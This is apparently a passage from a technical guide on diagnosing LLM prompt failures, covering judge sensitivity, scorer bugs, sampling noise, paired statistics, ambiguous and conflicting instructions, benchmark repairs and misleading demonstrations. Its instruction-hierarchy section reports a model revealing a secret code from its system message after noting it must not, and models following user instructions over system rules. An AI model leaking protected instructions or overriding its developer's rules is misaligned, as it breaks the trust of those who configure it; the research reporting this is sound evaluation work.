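Using a judge also adds a second prompt to the test, and *JudgeSense* (2026) objects that Hua and colleagues' remedy does not establish how much the judge's own verdicts depend on wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judge prompts led to the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions for one judge model and 7 of 10 for another. Ten questions are very few, though, and those judges were choosing the better of two responses, a looser task than comparing an answer with a reference. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) keeps two experiments separate: rewording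 the tested model's prompt to learn about the model, and rewording the judge's prompt to learn about the judge. An auditor can easily do the same by keeping the judge's prompt fixed while editing the task prompt, then having the judge mark the stored outputs again with its own prompt reworded. A person should also mark a sample without knowing which version of the task prompt produced each output.

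### Sensitivity that remains after better scoring

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models for prompt sensitivity on four benchmarks of facts and mathematics. They graded free-form answers for meaning or, in mathematics, after converting equivalent numbers to one form. They also screened their paraphrases twice for changes of meaning, which earlier work had sometimes checked loosely. For example, one "sensitive" pair in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) replaces "city" with "geographical location", which changes the question.

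Average accuracy typically changed by 0–5%, much as Hua and colleagues would predict, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 0.48 points when Faghih and colleagues used its majority answer across paraphrases instead of its answer to the original wording. The label changed on 16.47% of questions, or about 84 of 511. The labels were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so some of these changes may have been between the last two. Some may also be due to chance, because the researchers assumed that a model set to pick its most probable answer would give the same answer every time.

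Embedding models provide a cleaner test of the scoring explanation because they return numbers, so there is no answer to extract. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) gave six of these models about 40 differently worded instructions for each of 11 tasks. The standard deviation of the scores was 2–6% of their average for a typical task, but reached 30–45% in some cases. The models were small, and embedding text is a different job from writing answers, but the results show that prompt sensitivity can occur without answer extraction.

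The evidence supports Hua and colleagues on average scores but not on individual questions. A diagnosis usually begins with individual failures, so an auditor can't dismiss a changed answer just because the average stayed the same.

### Faults in the program that runs the test

The program that applies the edits and collects the marks can also have faults. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the faults they found in their own program while testing two small models on five safety benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. Fixing these faults changed the verdict for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. One case doesn't show how common such faults are, but it gives testers specific things to look for.

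Some edits never reached the scored prompt. One edit was supposed to change the labels of the answer options, but it stored the new style in a field that the prompt-building code ignored. The researchers repaired that code without noticing that the scorer used a separate copy of it, so every formatting edit on two of the benchmarks left the scored prompt unchanged. Such a test would show perfect stability however sensitive the model was to formatting. A tester can catch this error by saving the exact text the model receives and comparing it with the unedited version character by character.

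The answer-extraction program also failed, parsing only 44% of one model's outputs on TruthfulQA and marking the rest wrong. An edit to the prompt that changed how the answers were phrased could therefore change the score even if the model chose the same options. To check for this, evaluators can report the share of outputs parsed under each version of the prompt and read the outputs that could not be parsed. Li and colleagues require at least 95% of outputs to be parsed.

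The tester must also decide how to count outputs that the scoring program can't parse. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that left these outputs out of the total. Gemma-4 produced only two parseable outputs in 1,000, but both were correct, so it scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%. On another benchmark, the script limited each answer to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because the scorer counted stray letters in the error messages as answers. Reading a few of the outputs would have revealed the problem. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

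Li and colleagues fixed their parsing problem by switching to the probabilities of the answer options, which need no parsing. *Flaw or Artifact?* found that this method exaggerated sensitivity. Berriche and colleagues compared both methods on one benchmark and found that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on its written answers and 86.6% by probability, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% on its written answers and 59.2% by probability. Since neither method is a safe default, the tester should score the written answer if the application will use it, as the shop audit does, and make sure it is extracted correctly.

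Switching to probabilities also introduced a fault. The new scorer requested probabilities for only the 50 most probable next fragments. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, usually neither answer word was among them, so the scorer treated both as impossible and fell back on the same label each time. As a result, the measured effect of formatting and rewording was exactly zero. Requesting the probabilities of the answer words themselves fixes this. An effect of exactly zero is also a good reason to inspect the raw values.

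The last of these faults concerned interpretation. Li and colleagues summarised each result as

ratio = |Δ_target| / max(|Δ_format|, |Δ_wording|, 0.01),

where each Δ is the average change in score after one kind of edit, and the target edit changes the thing that the benchmark is meant to measure. On TruthfulQA, the target edit reverses the correct answer, so a competent model should get a high ratio. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it swaps the social group mentioned in the question, and a fair model should not change its answer. Its ratio would be zero, the worst possible value. Qwen-2.5 did get zero on BBQ, but its accuracy was 0.34 on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing. A tester can avoid this trap by writing down the expected result of each edit, as in the lamp example, and reporting the changes separately. The unedited score should also be clearly better than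 guessing.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

A model's random choice of each fragment favours the likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly. If fragment i has the raw score zᵢ, then at temperature T its probability is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only two fragments are possible, with raw scores of 2 and 1. The model picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. This share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

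Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, though, because the raw scores can fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that a service processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. If two fragments are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these fluctuations are significant for fragments with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

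Random variation differs widely between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 14 models answered the same 294 questions twice, and 221 of the 4,116 marks (5.37%) changed between the runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. A tester therefore can't assume that one model's rate applies to another, and should run the unedited prompt at least twice on the model being tested to measure its variation.

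Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, give a formula that separates this noise from the effect of wording. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the item, P the version of the prompt and R the run. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)].

The first term measures how much items differ in difficulty, the second how much the success rate on an item differs between wordings, and the third how much the mark varies between identical runs. Suppose a model solves an item 80% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. The variance between wordings is only 0.01, while the average variance between runs is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)/2 = 0.20. Someone who ran each wording once could not separate the two variances and might attribute both to the wording. Romanou and colleagues used a single run per prompt, so their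 estimate that wording accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's marks is an upper limit, as they acknowledge.

Even a change in output that exceeds the noise may have nothing to do with the purpose of the edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the result of the gender swap is weak evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one that alters about as much text. This method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies. For the shop order, the auditor could compare deleting the older order with deleting a harmless passage of similar length.

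### Comparing the same items in pairs

Suppose the firm tests an edit on 200 orders. The model gets 150 right before the edit and 136 after it. This constructed table shows what happened to each order:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 136 | 64 | 200 |

If the edit made no difference, an order whose mark changed would be as likely to turn right as to turn wrong. The 34 changes should then behave like 34 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10, in either direction:

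p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀¹⁰ C(34, k) / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.024.

By the common threshold of 0.05, the edit made a difference.

Someone who kept only the totals would have to treat the two runs as if they used different orders. The standard test then divides the difference in accuracy by its expected random error:

z = (0.75 − 0.68) / √(2 × 0.715 × 0.285 / 200) ≈ 1.55,

which gives a p of about 0.12. The same data now appear inconclusive. This test has to allow for the possibility that the second run happened to draw harder orders, which is impossible when the orders are the same. The paired comparison puts the loss of accuracy at about 7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 12.6. The unpaired interval runs from −1.8 to 15.8.

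Pairing doesn't always produce a smaller p. If 54 orders had turned wrong and 40 had turned right, the totals would still be 150 and 136, but p would be about 0.18. With that many changes in both directions, a net loss of 14 is unremarkable. So readers can't judge the difference if a report gives only the two accuracies and not how many orders changed in each direction.

The same mistake can occur in a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the tested items and recalculating the result for each. Li and colleagues' program originally drew the unedited and edited results separately, which broke the link between each item's two results. For one model, the resulting interval was 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5. They have no controlled before-and-after comparison, so the evidence for this fault is mainly the statistical argument. Evaluators can check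 for it by confirming that whenever the program draws an item, it uses all of that item's marks together.

A p-value of 0.024 doesn't identify which orders the edit affected. At the noise rate of 5.37% from the two-run study, repeating the test would change the marks of about 11 orders in 200. Some of the 24 failures may be due to this noise, so the auditor should rerun an order before studying it closely. The auditor should also alternate edited and unedited prompts. If all the edited ones run in the afternoon and the service performs worse then, the extra failures will look like an effect of the edit.

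### Repeated runs and multiple edits

A few reruns may not reveal an occasional failure. If the model gets an order wrong one time in ten, five runs will all be right 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. Comparing two prompts on a single order also takes many runs. A drop from nine right answers out of ten before an edit to five out of ten after it could still be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test, which suits independent runs of one item, gives a p of about 0.14.

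Five runs of 200 orders produce 1,000 marks, but the five marks for each order share its difficulty, so they don't count as five separate orders. The simplest solution is to calculate each order's success rate before and after the edit and analyse the 200 differences. *Nudgeability* (2026), a study of how models respond to hints about confidence, similarly keeps all the runs of a question together in its bootstrap. Closely related items also need to be grouped. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with their paraphrases, but the prompts came from only 34 families of scenarios, so it grouped them by family when calculating its intervals.

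Testing many edits also makes a false positive more likely. If 20 edits have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. When they compared the edits with harmless ones, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at a threshold of 0.05.

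Holm's method corrects for running several tests. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Suppose the firm tested five edits and got 0.004, 0.024, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60. The first passes because it is below 0.05/5 = 0.010. The second, from the edit in the table above, fails because it is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Whether that edit counts as harmful depends on how many others the firm tried, so the auditor should record them all, including those that had no effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this correction to test which features of wording make judges agree more, and found none that did so consistently.

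An edit that fails the test may still be harmful, and the interval shows which effects remain possible. In *PlotPick*, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.3, which is narrow enough to reject the originally reported gain of at least 1 point. A test on 20 orders would have an interval many times wider and could miss a serious loss, so the auditor would need more orders before ruling out the edit.

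## Testing for unclear or conflicting instructions

Once the auditor has confirmed that an answer is wrong and that the failure recurs, it is sensible to check the instruction first, because testing it may take only one added sentence. An instruction is ambiguous if its words have more than one reasonable meaning, as "total" does in the shop order. It is underspecified if it omits a requirement. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that says "sort the records" when the test accepts only descending order by a secondary key that the prompt never names. Every word in the prompt is plain, but two reasonable readers would still write different programs. Ambiguity and underspecification overlap, since an ambiguous word leaves out the detail that would fix its meaning, and the same test works for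 both.

Two instructions conflict when no answer can satisfy both. The shop prompt would contain a conflict if it asked for "the amount to the cent" and later for "all amounts in whole numbers". The fix would be to delete one instruction or state which takes priority, because adding detail to either would leave the conflict in place.

### Scoring an answer against every reading

To test for ambiguity, the auditor first lists the reasonable readings of the instruction and works out the correct answer under each, then compares the model's answers with the whole list. The order from the audit is a poor test case because several possible causes lead to the same 100.00, so different figures are needed to distinguish them. Suppose the goods cost 240.00, the discounts are still 10% and 10%, the tax is 20%, and the older order still came to 100.00.

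| What the model may have done | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read "total" as the amount due | 240.00 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 1.20 | 233.28 |
| Read "total" as the price of the goods | 240.00 | 240.00 |
| Read "total" as the discounted price before tax | 240.00 × 0.90 × 0.90 | 194.40 |
| Added the two discounts together | 240.00 × 0.80 × 1.20 | 230.40 |
| Ignored the discounts | 240.00 × 1.20 | 288.00 |
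| Copied the older order | none | 100.00 |

The first three answers are correct under some reading of "total", and the other three are wrong under any reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auditor writes 60 such orders with different prices. The model gives the price of the goods for 41 of them, the amount due for 13, and an answer that fits no reading for the other 6. Ordinary scoring would count the 41 and the 6 together as 47 failures. The auditor then adds "Here, 'total' means the amount the customer has to pay" and reruns all 60. The auditor should leave the old demonstrations out of both runs, because they also suggest adding up the lines, which gives the price of the goods.

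Only readings that fit the rest of the prompt belong on the list. If the item table has the heading "Amounts payable", the price of the goods is no longer a reasonable reading. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark in which investigators had access to the whole code repository, because nearby code and conventions can often resolve an apparent gap in the task description. Someone auditing a prompt can run a similar check by showing a few colleagues exactly what the model received and asking what they would answer.

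Even if the clarified prompt gets 54 orders right, the definition may not be the reason, because the added sentence also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the instruction. A control sentence can rule this out. "Here, 'give' means to write the answer in your reply" has the same form and word count as the clarification, but it defines a word that nobody misunderstood. If the model gets 15 orders right with the control and 54 with the clarification, the definition made the difference. If it gets about 50 right with both, the extra sentence helped for some other reason, and the result is no longer evidence of ambiguity. A sentence defining "this order" would be a bad control because it could steer the model away from the older order and so remove a distractor.

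### Keeping the answer out of the clarification

A clarification can also give away how to do the task. "The amount the customer has to pay" only explains what the firm wants, while "Take off each discount in turn, then add the tax" gives the steps for calculating it. A model that could not have chosen those steps may now succeed by following them, so its success doesn't show whether the original instruction was unclear or the model lacked a capability. A hint such as "the answer should be a little over 233" is worse because it gives away the answer itself. The auditor can avoid leaking answers by writing one clarification for all the orders and testing it on orders that weren't used to write it. This test doesn't rule out leaking the method, because the same method works for every order.

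A detail can be either a method or a missing fact, depending on what the prompt already contains. The shop order states that the second discount applies to the reduced price, so repeating this only helps the model with the calculation. If the order just listed "10% off" twice, adding that sentence would supply a missing fact.

SWE-Bench Pro is a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide whether the model's code passes. When software engineers repaired the collection, each instruction had to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). One faulty instruction told the model which error-handling block to change inside which function. The repaired version states only which error the application must raise when decryption fails.

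A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a program from the repaired text alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. A firm can copy this check by giving the clarified instruction and a few orders to a colleague who doesn't know the answers. The check shows that the text is sufficient, but an instruction that contains the whole solution would pass even more easily, so somebody also has to check that the text doesn't give the solution away. People can disagree about whether it does. Engineers rejected the reported fault in 45 tasks, and in 26 of those the alleged fault was that the instruction gave the solution away.

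### Separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge

An auditor with many prompts may want to score how ambiguous each one is. The spread of a model's answers is not enough, since answers can vary because the question is unclear or because the model doesn't know the answer. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes by clarifying the prompt in several ways and checking how the answers change.

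Their measure uses entropy, which is zero if the answer is always the same and grows as the answers spread out:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Here p(y) is the share of runs that give answer y. Two equally common answers have an entropy of one bit. A second model writes a set of clarifications C for the prompt X, the first model answers each clarified version several times, and the researchers pool all the answers. The entropy of the pool then splits into two parts:

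H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E_C[H(Y | X, C)].

The last term is the average entropy of the answers after a clarification. The term I(Y; C | X) measures ambiguity by how much one learns about the answer from knowing which clarification the model received.

Take "Give the total" for the order with goods at 240.00, and suppose that two clarifications are equally likely. With "the price of the goods", the model always answers 240.00. With "the amount due", it always answers 233.28. Half the pooled answers are 240.00 and half are 233.28, so

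- total entropy = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit
- average entropy after clarification = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 bits
- shared information = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

All the uncertainty is ambiguity, and a better instruction would remove it.

Now suppose the instruction already asks for the amount the customer has to pay, so that the two clarifications only restate it. Under both, the model answers 233.28 half the time and 230.40 half the time, because it sometimes adds the discounts together. The pool again has two equally common answers:

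- total entropy = 1 bit
- average entropy after clarification = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit
- shared information = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

None of the uncertainty is ambiguity, and rewriting the instruction would be a waste of time.

The total here is the entropy of the pool, not of the answers to the original prompt. This matters because a model may settle on one reading and give the same answer every time. Its answers to "Give the total" could all be 240.00, so their entropy would be zero, but the clarifications would still reveal the full bit of ambiguity.

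Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, drawing ten answers for each input and grouping those with the same meaning. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions labelled by people as ambiguous or clear, the ambiguity score ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the entropy of answers to the unclarified questions and 50% for guessing. On instructions that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, the ambiguity score achieved 81.3% and plain entropy 66.0%. When they replaced the generated clarifications with the datasets' own, the ambiguity score achieved 89.8% on the questions and 96.7% on the instructions. A large part of the error therefore came from readings that the clarifying model had missed. For example, one ambiguous question was about the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. A model that considers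 only one country will produce no clarifications for it.

A tester can also clarify only the instruction, or only the item, to find which of them is ambiguous. To check the clarifications themselves, Hou and colleagues measured the ambiguity of the inputs again after clarifying them, and it fell sharply. If it had stayed high, the clarifications would not have been resolving much. With small samples, chance alone can produce a nonzero score. If a model that is equally likely to give either of two answers happens to split 6 to 4 under one restatement and 4 to 6 under the other, the formula gives about 0.03 bits of ambiguity where there is none. Running the method on a few uninformative sentences like the "give" control shows how large these chance scores can be.

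### Varying the model as well

Entropy that remains after clarification doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. If a prompt asks for heads or tails at random, a perfect model should still give each answer half the time after any clarification. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the earlier method. It accepts that method's interpretation only where the user's intention determines the answer, as in the shop order but not in a request for a random choice or a forecast.

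Their extension varies the model as well as the clarification. Let Z be the intended reading and Θ the model. Let q_{Z,Θ} be the distribution of one model's answers under one reading, q_Θ that model's average over the readings, and q the average over everything. Then

H(q) = E[H(q_{Z,Θ})] + E[KL(q_{Z,Θ} ‖ q_Θ)] + E[KL(q_Θ ‖ q)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The terms, from left to right, measure the randomness left when the reading and the model are both fixed, how much a model's answers depend on the reading, and how much the models disagree.

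Suppose the instruction is clear, but one model always answers 233.28 and another always answers 230.40. Each model's answers have zero entropy on their own, so the method of Hou and colleagues finds no uncertainty in either model. The pooled answers have one bit of entropy, all of it in the last term. The auditor learns that at least one model is wrong about the discounts. If both models made the same mistake, the last term would be zero, so agreement between models doesn't show that they are right.

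Vashurin and colleagues tested the extension on 1,000 questions about short passages, pairing each intact passage with a version that had the key information deleted. Across three groups of models, the middle term ranked the damaged version above the intact one 77–79% of the time, a small gain over the 73–78% for plain entropy without clarifications. The gain was larger on AmbigQA, where the middle term reached 60–67% and plain entropy was no better than guessing. Plain entropy was better than any of the three terms at predicting which clear questions the models would get wrong. The split is therefore useful for deciding whether to rewrite a prompt, but less useful for finding wrong answers.

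Neither method can recover the intended reading from the answers alone. The same even mix of two answers could come from a vague question or from a clear one with a random outcome. Telling these apart requires a list of plausible intentions, which the researchers had another model write. If nobody at the firm would ever use "total" to mean the price of the goods, a list that includes that meaning exaggerates the ambiguity.

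### Why a failed clarification doesn't rule out ambiguity

An instruction may have been unclear even if clarifying it doesn't help. The experiments in *What Prompts Don't Say* show why. The researchers drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that stated only some of them, and checked the outputs for all 20.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. Switching to another version of the same model lowered compliance by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers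 could skim. A prompt that fails after such an update may have been underspecified from the start.

However, stating every requirement can make a model less likely to meet each one. On average, a requirement was met 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If each of 19 requirements were met independently 85% of the time, about 5% of outputs would meet them all (0.85¹⁹). Some requirements conflicted, but others failed without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle longer lists.

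A clarification can fail because it adds another line to an already crowded prompt. The model may overlook it, or follow it and drop something else. Before ruling out ambiguity, the auditor should try the clarified instruction in a short prompt that contains only that instruction and the order. If the model now gives the amount due, the original instruction may well have been unclear, but the full prompt also contains too many demands. If the short prompt fails too, a missing capability becomes more likely. The auditor should also score every requirement after each clarification, because the model may improve on one and get worse on another.

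### Testing for a conflict

The added line may also contradict something elsewhere in the prompt, and models rarely point this out. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on prompts with incompatible instructions, such as two different styles for writing the same field name. A search for telltale phrases found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

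Larger models don't reliably flag conflicting instructions either. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks that differed in one controlled change. When that change introduced conflicting constraints, the models acted correctly on 90% of the clean versions but refused or asked for clarification on only 41% of the conflicting ones. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable because they used different tasks and different ways of detecting a complaint. In both, though, the lack of a complaint was weak evidence that the instructions were consistent.

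To test directly whether the two lines about rounding conflict, the auditor needs four prompts: one with only "to the cent", one with only "whole numbers", and two with both lines, one in each order. If the model follows each line on its own, but its choice between them depends on their order, the conflict is the cause. If it can't follow one of the lines even alone, the conflict isn't the whole problem. A demonstration that contradicts the instruction can cause the same problem, and the auditor can test for this by changing the demonstration.

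The order of two conflicting instructions strongly affects which one a model follows. When Laddha and colleagues put both in one message, 72–95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first. When the instructions were in separate messages, the share was only 23–63%. The wording was the same, so moving an instruction can change the answer without making the prompt any clearer.

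Placing an instruction in the system message does not guarantee that a model will follow it over a conflicting one, even though the system message carries the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file location, every model tested followed a policy over conflicting instructions less often when it came first in the system message (or its equivalent) than when the same text came first in a labelled user message.

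### Locating the stage at which the model failed

If the prompt does have a rule of priority, the model must identify the instructions that apply, work out which takes priority if they conflict, and write an answer that follows that decision. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* classifies failures by the first of these steps that goes wrong. A failure at any step can lead to the same wrong answer. For example, a model that writes "101" despite a higher-ranking instruction to give cents may have missed that instruction, ranked it too low, or ranked it correctly and then rounded anyway.

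The researchers placed an instruction in the system message and a conflicting request in the last user message, with up to eight harmless exchanges in between. For each failure, another model read the reasoning trace, which is the text that some models write before their final answer, and identified the stage where the model went wrong. When the two instructions were close together, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures on rules about the form of the answer were mostly failures to resolve the conflict. As the distance grew, it increasingly failed to identify the earlier instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke a safety rule, it had usually made the correct decision but failed to carry it out. In one case, it wrote in its trace that the answer must not contain a secret code, then revealed the code while rewriting the system message as pseudocode.

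The researchers treat a trace as diagnostic evidence, not as a full record of how the model reached its answer. It is most convincing for failures like the one with the secret code, where the trace contains the correct decision and the answer contradicts it. An instruction's absence from the trace is weaker evidence, because the model may have considered the instruction without writing it down, or written an explanation that had little to do with its choice. The method also needs a known order of priority. If two instructions of equal priority contradict each other, there is no correct decision to look for in the trace, and the fault is in the prompt.

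The auditor can use extra runs to check what the trace suggests. They can ask the model to list the instructions about rounding, then ask which takes priority, and finally delete the lower-priority one. If the model still rounds when only the instruction to give cents remains, priority can't be the whole problem.

A model that can identify conflicting instructions when asked about them may not have detected the conflict while answering the user. In one experiment, the system message required answers in English and the user asked for French. Gemma-4-31B-IT followed the system message 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. When asked directly whether there was a conflict, it detected one almost every time.

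### Requirements that only the scorer contains

Sometimes the instruction is clear and the model follows it, but the scorer checks for something else. The best evidence comes from programming benchmarks, because their hidden tests show what the scorer requires. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

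In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a correct program with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The audit covered tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so these percentages would be too high for the whole benchmark. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the rest.

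OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The more thorough repair by Dan and colleagues took 23 engineers 404 hours. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed another 89.

In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main fault was in the grading program or the computing environment, not in the instruction. In 141, the tests required something that the instruction never stated, and in 15 the instruction contradicted the tests. Together these make up about a fifth of the original benchmark. Most of the repairs for unstated requirements were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list. If a test depended on how the reference solution happened to be written, the engineers removed the task, because stating the requirement would have given the solution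 away.

In one of the repaired tasks, the model has to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the program has to use the name of its folder. The models returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test checked for "Sample", and the instruction didn't mention removing ".app". After the engineers added this detail, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which no model had done before.

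Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every system tested on the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15. The added text probably explains much of the improvement, but the engineers also repaired the grading program, and the later runs included other models. Running the same models on the old and new instructions, with the new grading program for both, would isolate the effect of the wording.

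The problem also occurs outside programming. Wang and colleagues had a model audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7%. In mathematics, where answers are short and easy to mark, 65% of the major faults were in the instructions. When people checked 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches, so the 25.7% figure is approximate.

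For the shop audit, the equivalent check is to find the words in the prompt that require each thing the scorer enforces. If the scorer rejects "101.25 euros" because it expects a bare number, and the prompt never asks for one, the fault is in the prompt or the scorer. Reading the rejected answers also helps. Dan and colleagues had a model review failed attempts for solutions that fit a reasonable reading of the instruction, and this found 39 suspect tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed.

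An instruction can be incomplete even when a model passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Another model could follow the same description just as well and fail because it had never seen those notes.

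## Testing whether the examples in the prompt teach the wrong rule

When the auditor tested the word "total" on 60 orders, they left out the prompt's two examples because those also suggest adding up the lines. Examples need separate tests because they may contradict one another or the instruction, or may never show an operation that the new item requires. A missing operation is the hardest of these faults to notice because every example can still be correct.

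### A discount that the demonstrations never show

Take a simpler version of the shop prompt, with two demonstrations and no discounts:

- items 50, tax 10%, answer 55
- items 40, tax 10%, answer 44

Let p be the price of the items, d the discount and t the tax rate. Two rules fit both demonstrations:

- add tax: p(1 + t)
- subtract the discount, then add tax: p(1 − d)(1 + t).

The two rules' answers differ by pd(1 + t), where p is the item total, d the discount rate and t the tax rate, so they match whenever there is no discount. A test order with items totaling 100, a 20% discount and 10% tax separates them. "Add tax" gives 100 × 1.10 = 110, and "subtract the discount, then add tax" gives 100 × 0.80 × 1.10 = 88. Other likely mistakes give 80 if the model forgets the tax, 90 if it taxes the full price and then subtracts 20, and 55 or 44 if it copies an answer from a demonstration. An answer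 of 110 therefore means the model followed "add tax". This doesn't establish that the demonstrations taught it the rule, since it might ignore discounts even without them.

More demonstrations of the same kind won't help. An undiscounted order is equally likely under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a hundred such orders still give a ratio of 1. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, illustrate this with cities. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals. If the model learned the intended task in training, and the demonstrations tell it apart from its rivals, their theory limits the error after N demonstrations to

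error ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε,

where β and ε are constants and α measures how strongly an average demonstration favours the intended rule over its closest rival. When every demonstration fits both rules, α is zero and adding more does nothing.

The researchers checked this with three rules, which add, subtract or multiply two numbers and then keep the remainder after dividing by 17. The pair (0, 0) is uninformative because all three rules turn it into 0, while 242 other pairs are informative because each rule gives a different answer. When the demonstrations contained only (0, 0), the calculated evidence was exactly zero for any number of demonstrations up to 64. The researchers also trained small networks on the task. When every demonstration used an informative pair, the networks' average error fell from 50% after one demonstration to 6% after eight. When only a quarter of the demonstrations did,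 the error was still 45% after eight and took 64 demonstrations to reach 5%.

### Finding out whether the demonstrations caused the error

Before running the model, the auditor can list the operations in the task contract and check which ones the demonstrations use. If none of them uses the discount, the following tests show whether that matters. The table assumes that the instruction clearly calls for the amount due and that the model can calculate a discount.

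| Test | Change | Result if the demonstrations taught "add tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all demonstrations | Keep only the instruction and the order | 88 |
| Add one that rules out the wrong rule | Put "items 60, discount 25%, tax 10%, answer 49.50" in place of the order for 40 | 88 |
| Replace one with another uninformative one | Put "items 70, tax 10%, answer 77" in the same place | Still 110 |
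| Reorder | Swap the two original demonstrations | Still 110 |
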